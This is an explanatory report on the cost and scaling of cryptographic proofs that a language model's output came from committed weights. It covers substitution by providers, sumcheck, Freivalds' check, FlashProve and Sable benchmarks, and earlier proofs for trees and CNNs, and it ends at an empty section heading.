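# Efficiency limits of cryptographic proofs for large language models

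## What does a cryptographic proof of a model's output show, and what does it cost?

A cryptographic proof of inference is a file that the operator of an AI model attaches to the model's output. It lets someone else check that the output follows from a given input under one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The checker does not need the weights or have to rerun the model. Research on such proofs began before today's chatbots. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses 27 studies from June 2017 to August 2025. The early systems handled small networks. Large language models, which can have hundreds of billions of weights, are much harder to cover, mostly because of the computation needed to make the proof.

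### The model-substitution problem

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model normally receives no evidence of which model produced the reply. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalizes this problem. The provider advertises one model, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt, but may answer with a different one, deliberately or by accident. The substitute could be a smaller model of the same family (8 billion weights where the customer pays for 70 billion), a model from another family, or a retrained variant. In *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving the replies of commercial services, Song (2026) lists ways to save resources while keeping the same model name: using coarser number formats, skipping layers, shortening the context, reducing the reasoning budget, or reusing an old answer. Parties other than the developer can also change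 the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which presents the company's prototype prover FlashProve, mentions routing services that swap in another model to save money and attackers who alter the text before it reaches the customer.

There is some evidence that this happens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's outputs with those of the real model, and three more deviated substantially. Because these were resellers, the result provides little evidence about the developers' own services. A weaker model can also pass a fingerprint test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which one did so after suitable retraining.

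Partial substitution is harder still to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers an endpoint that sends each request to a cheaper model with some small probability. If that probability is 5%, an auditor who sends 100 prompts will almost certainly receive at least one substituted answer, but must distinguish about five substituted answers from the ordinary variation among honest deployments. Even a successful audit of this kind applies only to the endpoint as a whole and can't show which model produced the particular reply a customer relied on.

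An outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A regulator might want to check that a provider's chips are serving approved models, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Rerunning the model on the same prompt would be the obvious test in these cases, but it requires the weights, which most commercial developers keep secret because they cost a great deal to produce.

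### From commitment to check

The prover, usually the provider, makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. Both do their arithmetic in a finite field, which in the simplest case is the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 is 2 and 3 × 5 is 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Every result is exact and stays within a fixed size. Suppose a model has only two weights, 3 and 5, which it multiplies by two input numbers before adding the products. On the input (2, 4) it computes 6 + 20 = 26, which is 5 modulo 7.

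Before any request arrives, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that binds the provider to those exact weights without revealing them. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, gives the example of a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. A bare hash of the two-weight model would still bind the provider, but it wouldn't hide the weights, because anyone could hash all 49 possible pairs and look for the match. A hiding commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random value.

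When a request comes in, the provider runs the model and keeps the intermediate results. These results and the weights form the witness, which is the set of secret values that the prover uses. In the example, the witness consists of the weights 3 and 5 and the two products, which are both 6 modulo 7. The verifier has the input (2, 4), the output 5 and the commitment. Without the commitment, the proof would show only that some weights produce the output from the input, and a cheating provider could always find weights that do. In the example, the weights 6 and 0 also turn (2, 4) into 5.

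Proof systems commonly express the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications over the field. Peng and colleagues divide the rest of the proof system into three algorithms. Key generation turns the circuit into public parameters for the prover and the verifier. The proving algorithm takes the public values and the witness and returns a proof. The verifying algorithm takes the public values and the proof, without the witness, and returns "accept" or "reject".

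It may seem odd that anyone can check a computation without seeing its contents. Many systems rely on a fact about polynomials, which is that two different ones agree at only a few points. Suppose a prover claims that (t + 1)(t + 2) equals t² + 4t + 2. The correct answer is t² + 3t + 2, and the false one agrees with it only at t = 0. A verifier who tries a random t modulo 7 misses the error one time in seven. Modulo the 31-bit prime chosen by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for openly published language models, the verifier would miss it about one time in 2.1 billion. Actual proofs encode the whole run of the model in polynomials and test those at random points. (The sumcheck protocol, on which many of them rest, reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a claim about one such point.)

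The prover must fix its values before it learns the point, or it could arrange for the error to be zero there. In an interactive protocol, the verifier sends the point after the prover has fixed its values. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this exchange by having the prover compute the point as a hash of everything it has fixed so far, which anyone can recompute later.

Soundness means that a false statement has only a negligible probability of passing the check. In the polynomial example, soundness is poor with the field of seven elements and much better with the large field. Solberg puts the soundness error for *Sable* at 2⁻¹⁰³, roughly one chance in 10³¹, assuming the hash function behaves like a random one. An error this small is reasonable because a dishonest provider can make failed attempts in private and publish only a success. Song's analysis allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts over the life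 of a service.

Succinctness means that the proof is short and that checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation. Solberg's proof for running 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, is 134.8 MiB, less than half a per cent of the size of the weights at one byte each. Solberg regards that size as acceptable only to a patient verifier such as an auditor. Researchers use the term "succinct" loosely, and it also covers Wang's design, whose proofs do not grow with the model.

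A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. *Sable* lacks this property, and Solberg calculates that if a provider used proofs of this kind for a secret model, they would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs. Zero knowledge limits only what the verifier learns from the proof, so the model's answers can still reveal information. For example, a customer who queries the two-weight model with (1, 0) gets 3, which is the first weight, and can work out the second from the earlier answer. Cryptographers use the term zkSNARK, for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", for a proof that has all these properties and needs no back-and-forth between the parties. "Of knowledge" refers to a slightly stronger form of soundness, under which the prover must hold a valid witness.

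### What an accepted proof leaves open

An accepted proof shows only that the prover holds weights matching the commitment and that those weights turn this input into this output. The proof is equally valid whether the output is true or false. It also doesn't show that the model is safe, since a provider can commit to a dangerous model as easily as to a harmless one. A commitment becomes informative about safety when someone has tested the model behind it. If an evaluator demanded proofs during its tests, and customers later received proofs against the same commitment, they would know that the test results concerned the model that answered them. Where a model uses outside tools such as web search, Song explicitly excludes the truth of what those tools return.

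A proof also doesn't rule out other activity. Song describes the guarantee as one about possession of a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". A provider could run an unapproved model elsewhere, or send a cheaper model's replies to customers who never ask for proofs. This matters little to a customer who has a proof, but the regulator in Constantin's example would also need to know which chips exist and what they were doing the rest of the time.

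### How a language model produces text

The meaning of "output" in such a statement depends on how language models generate text. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each run of the network over a sequence of tokens, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next position. The serving software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it reaches a stop token or a length limit.

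In the first stage, called prefill, the hardware can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because the full prompt is known from the start. In the next stage, decoding, each pass has to wait for the previous pass to produce a token. A prover who starts after the reply is complete does not have to wait for tokens, because they are all known by then.

There are two common ways of picking the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random, with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their chances at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the first candidate's chance rises to 87% and the last one's falls below 2%.

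When a model samples its output, a single prompt has many legitimate replies, so the prompt and weights alone do not determine the output. Solberg therefore writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x is the prompt and r is a random seed that the server did not choose. Small differences also spread, because one changed token becomes part of the input to every later pass and the rest of the reply may diverge.

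### Six costs

Proving systems differ in how they distribute their resource use, and a comparison has to treat at least six kinds separately. FlashProve is a useful example because figures exist for all six. The table shows the figures that *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Pogorelec and Razzaq, 2026) reports for requests of 1,024 tokens to Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token.

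| Cost | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-off commitment time | Provider, once per commitment | About 39 minutes, covering about 16 million requests |
| Proving time | Provider, for every request | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Memory | Provider | One 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB in the host machine |
| Proof size | Provider sends it, verifier downloads it | 18.78 MB |
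| Verification time | Verifier | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Delay | Whoever is waiting for the proof | 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 requests |

The prover reaches 110 tokens per second by working on 24 requests together. For 1,024-token requests, this averages about nine seconds of proving time each, but the whole batch takes nearly four minutes. According to Razzaq, a request on its own runs at 17.41 tokens per second and so takes about one minute. The customer gets the proof sooner, but each token takes more than six times as much GPU time. Increasing the batch to 64 requests raises the rate only to 123 tokens per second, and Anthropic's performance guide warns that this size is unreliable on an 80 GB card. Memory therefore limits how much a provider can increase throughput by accepting longer delays.

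Papers often summarise the provider's burden as proving overhead, the computing time for the proof divided by the time for running the model normally. This ratio depends heavily on what counts as running the model normally. Pogorelec gives about 72 for FlashProve against a standard serving program on eight GPUs, and about 94 when that program runs at the heaviest load tested, because the program is more efficient at that load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 for *Sable*, but measures against a purpose-built engine that runs the integer version of the model, so the lower figure does not establish that *Sable* takes less computing time to prove an output. Prices are easier to interpret. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents of GPU rental for a 4,096-token request, or about $16 per million tokens.

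A small proof can also hide extra work for the prover. Wang obtains proofs of constant size by splitting the computation into pieces, proving each piece and merging the proofs in pairs, but every merge requires computing another proof. Commitments can have a limit on use that is easy to miss. The 39-minute commitment step adds a negligible amount of time per request when spread over 16 million requests, but a service that handled that many in a day would have to repeat it daily. *Sable*'s commitment never runs out, and because the weights are public, it can be simple enough for anyone to recompute from them.

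Proof systems sometimes achieve better performance by giving a weaker guarantee, which performance figures alone don't show. Song reports that an ordinary CPU checks one type of 8 MiB proof in about 10 milliseconds, over a thousand times faster than the verification times above. But these proofs cover only a random sample of the computation, and with the default settings, a provider that skipped just under half of the work on every reply could still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increase the computation needed for proving about 6.6-fold.

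## Why were linear models, decision trees and small classifiers easier to prove?

Researchers had working proofs for decision trees and small image classifiers by 2021, well before they had them for large language models. These smaller models use a few operations that hardly change from one input to the next, so a designer can tune one circuit for all inputs. They also have few weights, which keeps the witness small, and need only one pass to reach an answer.

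These models usually output a single label or number. Proof systems work with whole numbers and have to round the weights, but the small errors this causes usually don't change a label. If a classifier scores "cat" at 8.1 and "dog" at 3.4, rounding shifts both scores slightly but almost certainly leaves "cat" ahead.

### Linear models

The two-weight model in the previous section is a linear model. It computes a dot product, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. A linear credit-scoring model with 20 inputs does the same with 20 multiplications, and a proof of its score has to cover only those and the additions.

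Turning the score into a yes or no requires a comparison, which is awkward in a finite field because numbers modulo a prime wrap around, so none is larger than another. Provers commonly get around this by writing the difference in binary. Suppose a lender approves scores of 20 or more and the model's score is 26. The prover supplies the four binary digits 0110 for the difference of 6. The proof checks that each digit b is 0 or 1, using the equation b × (b − 1) = 0, and that the digits multiplied by their place values add up to 6. With a score of 18, the difference would be −2, which modulo a 31-bit prime is a number in the billions that four binary digits can't represent. The comparison takes five checks, one for each digit and one for the sum, and a comparison with a 16-bit difference takes 17.

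Proving such models still took far longer than running them. *Proof-of-Contribution-Based Design for Collaborative Machine Learning on Blockchain* (2023) reports proving times of 4 to 400 seconds on 16 processor cores, for models ranging from a simple regression to a recommendation network. Verification took the same time for every model because the proof system, Groth16, has a verification time that doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

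### Decision trees

A decision tree is a set of threshold tests. At each node, the program compares one feature of the input, such as income, with a threshold and goes left or right depending on the result. It stops at a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,023 tests, but each input goes through at most ten.

A proof needs to cover only those ten comparisons and show that the nodes on the path belong to the committed tree. To make this possible, the prover can hash the tree from the bottom up. Each node's hash covers its feature, its threshold and the hashes of the two nodes below it, so the top hash depends on the whole tree. The top hash, with a secret random value mixed in, serves as the commitment. For each prediction, the prover recomputes the hashes along the path inside the proof, using stored hashes for the branches not taken. The verifier learns the prediction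 without seeing the path.

Jiaheng Zhang, Zhiyong Fang, Yupeng Zhang and Dawn Song published proofs for decision trees in 2020. Their method also let the owner of a secret tree prove its accuracy on a given dataset. That is more useful to a prospective customer than a proof of one prediction, but the prover has to cover every example in the dataset. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop new protocols to validate integrity of machine learning models* (2021) reports that an accuracy proof takes under 300 seconds.

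Many companies use ensembles, which add up the predictions of many trees. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6 can hold 6,300 thresholds, but a prediction takes only 600 comparisons and adds 100 leaf values. At 17 checks per comparison, the comparisons require about 10,200 checks, plus 600 hashes to tie the paths to the commitment. A language model with 17 billion active weights performs roughly 17 billion multiplications per token, although a proof doesn't have to check them one by one.

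Training an ensemble involves the whole dataset and is much harder to prove. Earlier methods mostly used a general-purpose proof compiler to prove a check of the finished trees, which required a lot of computation from the prover. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead combines conditions from different stages of training into a single claim, and reports much shorter proving times with slightly larger proofs.

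### Small image classifiers

A convolutional neural network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over an image and computes a dot product at each position. This work is very regular and uses the same arithmetic as multiplying polynomials. Take a row of values 3, 4, 5 and a filter that adds to each value twice the one before it. The second and third results are 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. These are also the middle coefficients in the polynomial product (1 + 2t)(3 + 4t + 5t²) = 3 + 10t + 13t² + 10t³. A verifier can therefore test a whole row of results by comparing the two sides of this equation at a random t. At t = 2, for example, both sides equal 155.

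*zkCNN* (2021) uses this regularity. Computers can multiply large polynomials quickly by evaluating them at many points with the fast Fourier transform, multiplying the values pair by pair and converting the result back. *zkCNN* applies sumcheck to these steps. The prover's extra work grows only in proportion to the amount of data, more slowly than the work of the transform itself.

The rest of the network also suits this approach because it consists of layers, and proof systems based on sumcheck often work well for layered computations, as Peng and colleagues explain. The verifier starts with a claim about the output, and the protocol turns it into a claim about the previous layer, and so on back to the input. Between the convolutions, the network applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so requires the same kind of comparison as the credit score.

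*zkCNN* tested its method on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers and 15 million weights. The proof took 88.3 seconds to make and 59.3 milliseconds to check, and was 341 kilobytes in size. The stated speed-up of 1,264 times over an older system, vCNN, is an estimate. At that ratio, vCNN would have needed about 31 hours.

VGG-16 has remained a common benchmark. In *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025) cut the proving time to 12.6 seconds with a protocol designed for convolutions with many channels. They report an overhead of 10 times an ordinary CPU run, compared with more than 1,000 times for general-purpose systems. This implies that the ordinary run took about 1.3 seconds, and a faster baseline would make the overhead larger. Polyhedra, a company that sells proof technology, gives a time of about 2.2 seconds on a single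 CPU core. This figure is harder to assess because the preprint containing it describes no experimental setup, as *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article from the Italian IT company noze, points out.

### The Modulus Labs benchmark

Results like these are difficult to compare because each team chose its own models and hardware. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) ran the same set of networks through six proof systems: Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN. All six researchers worked at the company Modulus Labs, which first circulated the paper in January 2023. The paper was not posted to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, the field's main preprint server, until May 2026, so its results are more than three years older than that date suggests.

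The test networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then applies a simple function such as ReLU. Cao and colleagues measured how proving time and memory increased as they made the networks larger and deeper. The largest had 18 million weights, according to Kudelski Security's *ZKML verifiable machine learning using zero knowledge proof*. Peng and colleagues describe the results as trade-offs between time and memory, so the fastest system for a small network might not be able to handle the largest. Cao and colleagues concluded by arguing for a custom prover.

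They describe the overhead as "a 1000x compute blowup", but as noze notes, the timings just before that remark are 0.008 seconds to run a small network and 0.6 seconds to prove it with zkCNN's method, which is a factor of 75. A factor of 1,000 may well be right for general-purpose systems, since Qu and colleagues cite a similar number, but these two timings don't support it for zkCNN.

### General compilers

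Designing a protocol by hand for every type of model takes a lot of expert time. The compilers EZKL and ZKML instead produce the circuit automatically from a trained model in a standard file format. This is harder than translating each operation in turn, because ZKML lays the computation out as a grid of cells for the Halo2 proof system, and there are many ways to fill the grid (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024, *ZKML*).

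A prover can handle ReLU on a 16-bit number by splitting the number into binary digits, which uses 18 cells, or by using two cells and a lookup argument, which proves that the input and output appear as a pair in a fixed table. The table needs at least 65,536 rows, so for a single ReLU it may add more work than it saves. For about 262,000 ReLUs, the binary method would take between one million and eight million rows, depending on the layout, so the table may be the better choice. Such choices can change performance by a factor of 24, so the compiler estimates how much work different layouts would take before it picks one.

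This made a much wider range of models provable, including the recommendation model behind Twitter and a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. But the proofs still took a lot of memory. The small GPT-2, with about 82 million weights, was the largest model that Chen and colleagues could prove with less than a terabyte. Their compiler also requires inputs of a fixed length and does not support loops whose length varies, which makes it poorly suited to text.

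Some of the overhead of proving comes from using general-purpose tools. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that tools such as EZKL and ZKML can lose performance when they lack number formats that suit proofs and components specialised for the model. *ZKTorch* (2025) introduces a newer compiler that handles much larger models. Its tests included Llama 2 7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, and ran on a server with four terabytes of memory.

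### Certificates of fairness and robustness

For small networks, some researchers have gone from proving single outputs to proving properties that hold for many inputs. A classifier is locally robust at an input if no small change to that input alters the label. Individual fairness, a related property, means that similar people receive similar decisions. Researchers can't establish either property just by running the model, because there are too many inputs to try.

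Certification methods work with ranges instead. Suppose a model has weights 3 and −2, and both inputs lie between 1 and 2. The output must then lie between 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1 and 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every label's score. If the winning label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, the label cannot change.

*FairProof* (2024) presented a way to prove fairness certificates without revealing the model. Existing fairness work could only handle networks with about 100 weights, according to Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*. Their system, PANDA, proves robustness for networks with more than 2.9 million weights in five minutes, and a verifier can check the proof in ten seconds. Much of the gain comes from searching for good bounds with ordinary software, outside the proof. The prover then proves only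 that those bounds are valid, which takes four inequalities for each application of a function such as ReLU.

*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in earlier protocols of this type. Certification methods generally assume exact real numbers, while proof systems use rounded ones. For example, a certificate might require the winning label to lead by more than zero, where the lead is a sum of 100 terms, each rounded to two decimal places. Each term can be wrong by up to 0.005, and the total by up to 0.5. A true worst-case lead of −0.1 could therefore come out as +0.2, and the network would be certified when it should not be. The proof would correctly show that the rounded calculation gave +0.2, but the claim about the network would be false.

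Their system, Azkaban, avoids this by computing ranges guaranteed to contain the exact value despite rounding. It handles plain and convolutional networks, and proves individual fairness up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best previous protocol. Das and colleagues believe it is also the first to certify robustness in zero knowledge, but PANDA appeared a month earlier, and Zhong and colleagues refer to earlier systems for robustness.

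### What language models lack

A language model shares one of the advantages described above, because most of its work consists of dot products in a regular pattern, so methods based on sumcheck still apply. But Llama 4 Maverick has about 27,000 times as many weights as VGG-16, and between the dot products it uses functions such as softmax that are harder to prove than ReLU. It also needs a pass for every token of its reply, and the number of tokens isn't known in advance. Rounding errors are more likely to change its output than a classifier's single label, because two candidate tokens often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap their order.

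## How does the cost of a proof grow with the number of parameters?

Most of a language model's weights, also called parameters, sit in large matrices, and a forward pass consists mainly of multiplying intermediate values by those matrices. Checking a matrix product takes far fewer operations than computing it, so a prover can avoid checking every multiplication separately, which would take at least as much work as running the model, with slower arithmetic. But the prover still has to commit to the weights, store them and read them for each proof, and this work grows with the model's size.

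### One constraint for every multiplication

Suppose a matrix A has m rows and k columns, and a matrix B has k rows and n columns. Each entry of the product C = AB is a dot product of length k, and there are mn entries, so the usual method takes mkn multiplications. In a language model, A typically holds the intermediate values, with one row for each token, and B holds weights. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. Applying it to 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 × 8,192 × 8,192 multiplications, or about 69 billion.

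An arithmetic circuit that follows this method needs one constraint, an equation that the proof checks, for each multiplication. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) reports that even GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, would need more than a billion constraints if written as a single circuit. The single layer above would need 69 billion. Storing each product as a four-byte number in the prover's witness would alone take 275 GB.

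### Freivalds' check

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether a matrix product AB equals a given matrix C. His method chooses a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. The two are equal if AB = C.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 10), Br is (65, 87), and multiplying that by A gives (239, 543). Cr is also (239, 543). If someone changes the 50 in C to 51, the second entry of Cr becomes 553 and no longer matches that of A(Br). When the entries of r are random numbers modulo a prime p, a wrong matrix passes this check with probability at most 1/p.

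The test only multiplies matrices by vectors. It takes kn multiplications for Br, mk to multiply the result by A, and mn for Cr. For the 8,192-by-8,192 layer with 1,024 tokens, the total is about 84 million, 819 times fewer than the forward pass needs.

Freivalds' check isn't enough for a proof of inference, because whoever runs it needs all three matrices. A customer would have to hold the weights and do 84 million multiplications for this one layer. The sumcheck protocol uses the same idea but leaves almost all the work to the prover, who already has the matrices.

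### Sumcheck for a matrix product

Justin Thaler published an efficient version of sumcheck for matrix products in 2013, and provers such as Solberg's *Sable* still use it. It starts by turning each matrix into a polynomial. Number the rows and columns of the small matrix C as 0 and 1, and define

C̃(x, y) = 19(1 − x)(1 − y) + 22(1 − x)y + 43x(1 − y) + 50xy.

At x = 0 and y = 1, every term except the second is zero, so the polynomial gives 22, the entry in row 0 and column 1. x and y can also be other elements of the field. This polynomial is the multilinear extension of C, the only polynomial that matches all four entries and never raises a variable to a power above one. Larger matrices need more variables, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. A dimension of 8,192, or 2¹³, needs 13 variables.

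The verifier begins by choosing a random point. Suppose it is x = 3, y = 2. (Real challenges are random elements of a huge field, but small numbers are easier to follow.) The claimed product gives C̃(3, 2) = 38 − 88 − 129 + 300 = 121. The prover now has to show that A and B lead to the same number. By the definition of matrix multiplication,

C̃(3, 2) = Ã(3, 0) × B̃(0, 2) + Ã(3, 1) × B̃(1, 2).

To compute the right-hand side, the prover combines the two rows of A with the factors 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, which gives (7, 8). It combines the two columns of B with the factors 1 − 2 = −1 and 2, which gives (7, 9). The dot product is 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121, as required. Combining rows or columns in this way is called folding, and it resembles Freivalds' check applied from both sides. Folding accounts for nearly all of the prover's work on the product.

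The verifier hasn't seen the folded vectors, so the prover has to prove their dot product too. It replaces the position in the vectors with a variable t. The straight line through 7 and 8 is 7 + t, and the line through 7 and 9 is 7 + 2t. Their product is the round polynomial:

g(t) = (7 + t)(7 + 2t) = 2t² + 21t + 49.

The prover sends the three coefficients. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121, then chooses a random value for t, say 5, and computes g(5) = 204. This reduces the original claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about two numbers, that Ã(3, 5) × B̃(5, 2) = 204.

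For the final check, the verifier needs those two numbers, Ã(3, 5) = 12 and B̃(5, 2) = 17. The prover supplies the second with evidence that it agrees with the commitment to the weights. The first depends on the intermediate values that entered the layer. An earlier part of the model computed those values, so the claim that Ã(3, 5) = 12 becomes the starting point for proving that part.

If the prover cheats by changing the 50 in C to 51, C̃(3, 2) becomes 127, and the true round polynomial no longer adds up to the claimed value. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2t² + 21t + 52. At t = 5 this gives 207, which doesn't match 12 × 17 = 204. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a cheating prover's chance of success in this round is at most two divided by the size of the field.

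A longer dot product takes more rounds, one for each binary digit of the position, so k = 8,192 takes 13. In each round, the prover leaves one digit as a variable, sums over all values of the remaining digits and sends the resulting quadratic. The verifier checks the quadratic against the previous round's value and replaces that digit with a random number. The vectors halve in length each round, so the rounds take very little computation compared with the folding. The prover sends only 39 coefficients in total.

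The error is at most the number of rounds times the degree, divided by the size of the field. Here that bound is 26 divided by the field size, or about one in 82 million for a 31-bit prime. A provider could retry in private until a false proof passed. Solberg therefore draws the sumcheck challenges from an extension field, whose elements are each made of four 31-bit numbers, giving about 2¹²⁴ possible values.

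Systems that do use circuits can get a similar reduction. For ZK-DeepSeek, Yunxiao Wang combines matrix entries with powers of a random number, which lowers the number of constraints from the order of mkn to the order of mk + kn.

### Spreading the cost over many tokens

The table shows how the number of tokens affects the work for a single 8,192-by-8,192 layer. The prover's work is calculated as mk + kn + mn, where m is the number of tokens.

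| Tokens proved together | Multiplications in the forward pass | Prover's extra field operations | Prover's operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 million | 67 million | 67 million |
| 16 | 1.1 billion | 67 million | 4.2 million |
| 1,024 | 69 billion | 84 million | 82,000 |
| 16,384 | 1.1 trillion | 336 million | 20,500 |

With one token, the prover does about as many operations as the model, because each has to use every weight once. With more tokens, the model uses every weight again for each token, but the prover still folds the weight matrix only once, so proving many tokens together takes fewer operations per token. This benefit starts to flatten out at around 4,096 tokens, where the weights account for half of the prover's operations. Beyond that, most of the work comes from the intermediate values, which take 16,384 operations per token however many tokens there are.

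Doubling the number of inputs and outputs of a layer quadruples its weights but only doubles the intermediate values for each token. With enough tokens in one proof, the work needed to prove a matrix product therefore grows more slowly than the number of parameters as layers get wider.

Solberg's measurements show a smaller benefit for a complete proof. *Sable* proved four sequences of 4,096 tokens together in 2.74 times the time of one, saving about 31% per token. Part of that saving came from using the GPU more fully. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 57% longer than the four shorter ones because of attention, the part of the model that compares each token with all earlier ones. Attention multiplies intermediate values by one another, so there are no weights to share, and the work grows with the square of the sequence length.

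Batching can also create a privacy problem. Checking one of *Sable*'s batched proofs requires all the prompts and replies in it. A provider could safely combine requests from one customer, but combining requests from different customers would reveal their prompts to each other.

### Field arithmetic on a GPU

Operation counts understate proving time because field operations are slow. GPUs have special units that multiply 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and add up the results in bulk, but those units aren't built for arithmetic modulo a large prime. In *Sable*, multiplying two elements of the extension field takes 16 multiplications of 31-bit numbers, followed by four reductions modulo the prime.

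Solberg measured 371 billion of these extension-field multiplications per second on one GPU. On the same type of GPU, a standard serving program ran 4,096 tokens through the 32.5-billion-weight model in 0.46 seconds using 8-bit numbers. That is roughly 290 trillion multiplications per second, nearly 800 times Solberg's rate. A gap this large would cancel almost all of the 819-fold saving in the 1,024-token example. The gap is smaller for folding weights, because multiplying an ordinary 31-bit field element by an extension element takes four multiplications instead of 16.

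Matrix products are only part of the work. For a 4,096-token request, *Sable* commits to about 83 billion intermediate values, or 20 million per token, and makes 108 billion table lookups. These values and lookups mostly come from rounding, attention and the functions between the matrix products. They grow with the number of tokens, so proving more tokens together doesn't reduce the number per token.

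### Committing to the weights

Sumcheck ends with a claim about the value of the weight polynomial at a random point. The commitment must let the prover reveal this value and show that it is correct, which cryptographers call opening the commitment. With a simple hash of the weights, the prover would have to reveal all of them to do this.

*Sable* uses an error-correcting code. It treats a column of up to 8.4 million weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at twice as many points as there are weights, and hashes the results in a tree. For example, the weights 3 and 5 modulo 7 give the polynomial 3 + 5t, whose values at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 1, 6 and 4. Changing the second weight to 4 changes three of the four values, giving 3, 0, 4 and 1. Any two different columns disagree in more than half of their encoded values, so a prover that tries to open the wrong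 weights is very likely to fail when the verifier checks a random selection of positions.

The encoding and hashing cover every weight, including those that a particular request doesn't use, so the time grows with the total number of parameters. According to Solberg, zkLLM, an earlier prover for language models, took about 16 minutes to commit to a model with 13 billion weights, compared with FlashProve's 39 minutes for 400 billion. These systems use different methods and GPUs, so the two times don't show how either one scales. The provider commits once to each version of the model, so any retraining requires a new commitment.

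The prover has to open the commitment for every proof. It can reuse the hashes, but it has to read the weights again and combine all the claims about them into one. In *Sable*'s 4,096-token proof, weights make up about 29% of all the committed values. For 16,384 tokens in a single sequence, they make up about 5%. Short requests therefore take more proving work per token unless the provider can combine them.

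The proof also gets larger as the number of weights grows. *Sable* reveals four values from every column at each of 153 random positions, or about 2.4 KB per column. A model's 34 billion weights fill at least 4,000 columns and add about 10 MB to the proof. With the same layout, a trillion weights would add about 290 MB, not counting intermediate values.

### Memory

Proof systems often need more space for a weight than the model does. Providers can serve models with 4-bit weights, but a proof system that represents each weight as an element of a 31-bit field needs four bytes per weight. Many older systems, including zkLLM, use larger fields whose elements take 32 bytes each.

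| Parameters | 4 bits each | 4 bytes each | 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 28 GB | 224 GB |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | 1.6 TB | 12.8 TB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 4 TB | 32 TB |

A prover can store the weights in a compact form and convert them when needed. *Sable* stores them as 8-bit numbers, so its 32-billion-weight model takes up about 33 GiB. The encoded weights would take about 270 GB, more than the 214 GB in Solberg's machine. *Sable* avoids storing them by hashing the encoded values as it produces them and recomputing them later.

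The witness can be much larger than the weights. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, it takes up several terabytes, while the GPU has 96 GB of memory. A proof that doesn't fit in memory can't finish, however long the provider waits. Memory also limits batching. *Sable* ran out of GPU memory when Solberg tried to prove eight 4,096-token sequences together, and again with one sequence of about 32,000 tokens. A provider may therefore be unable to fit enough tokens into one proof to effectively spread out the work that the weights require.

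### Four ways to reduce the burden

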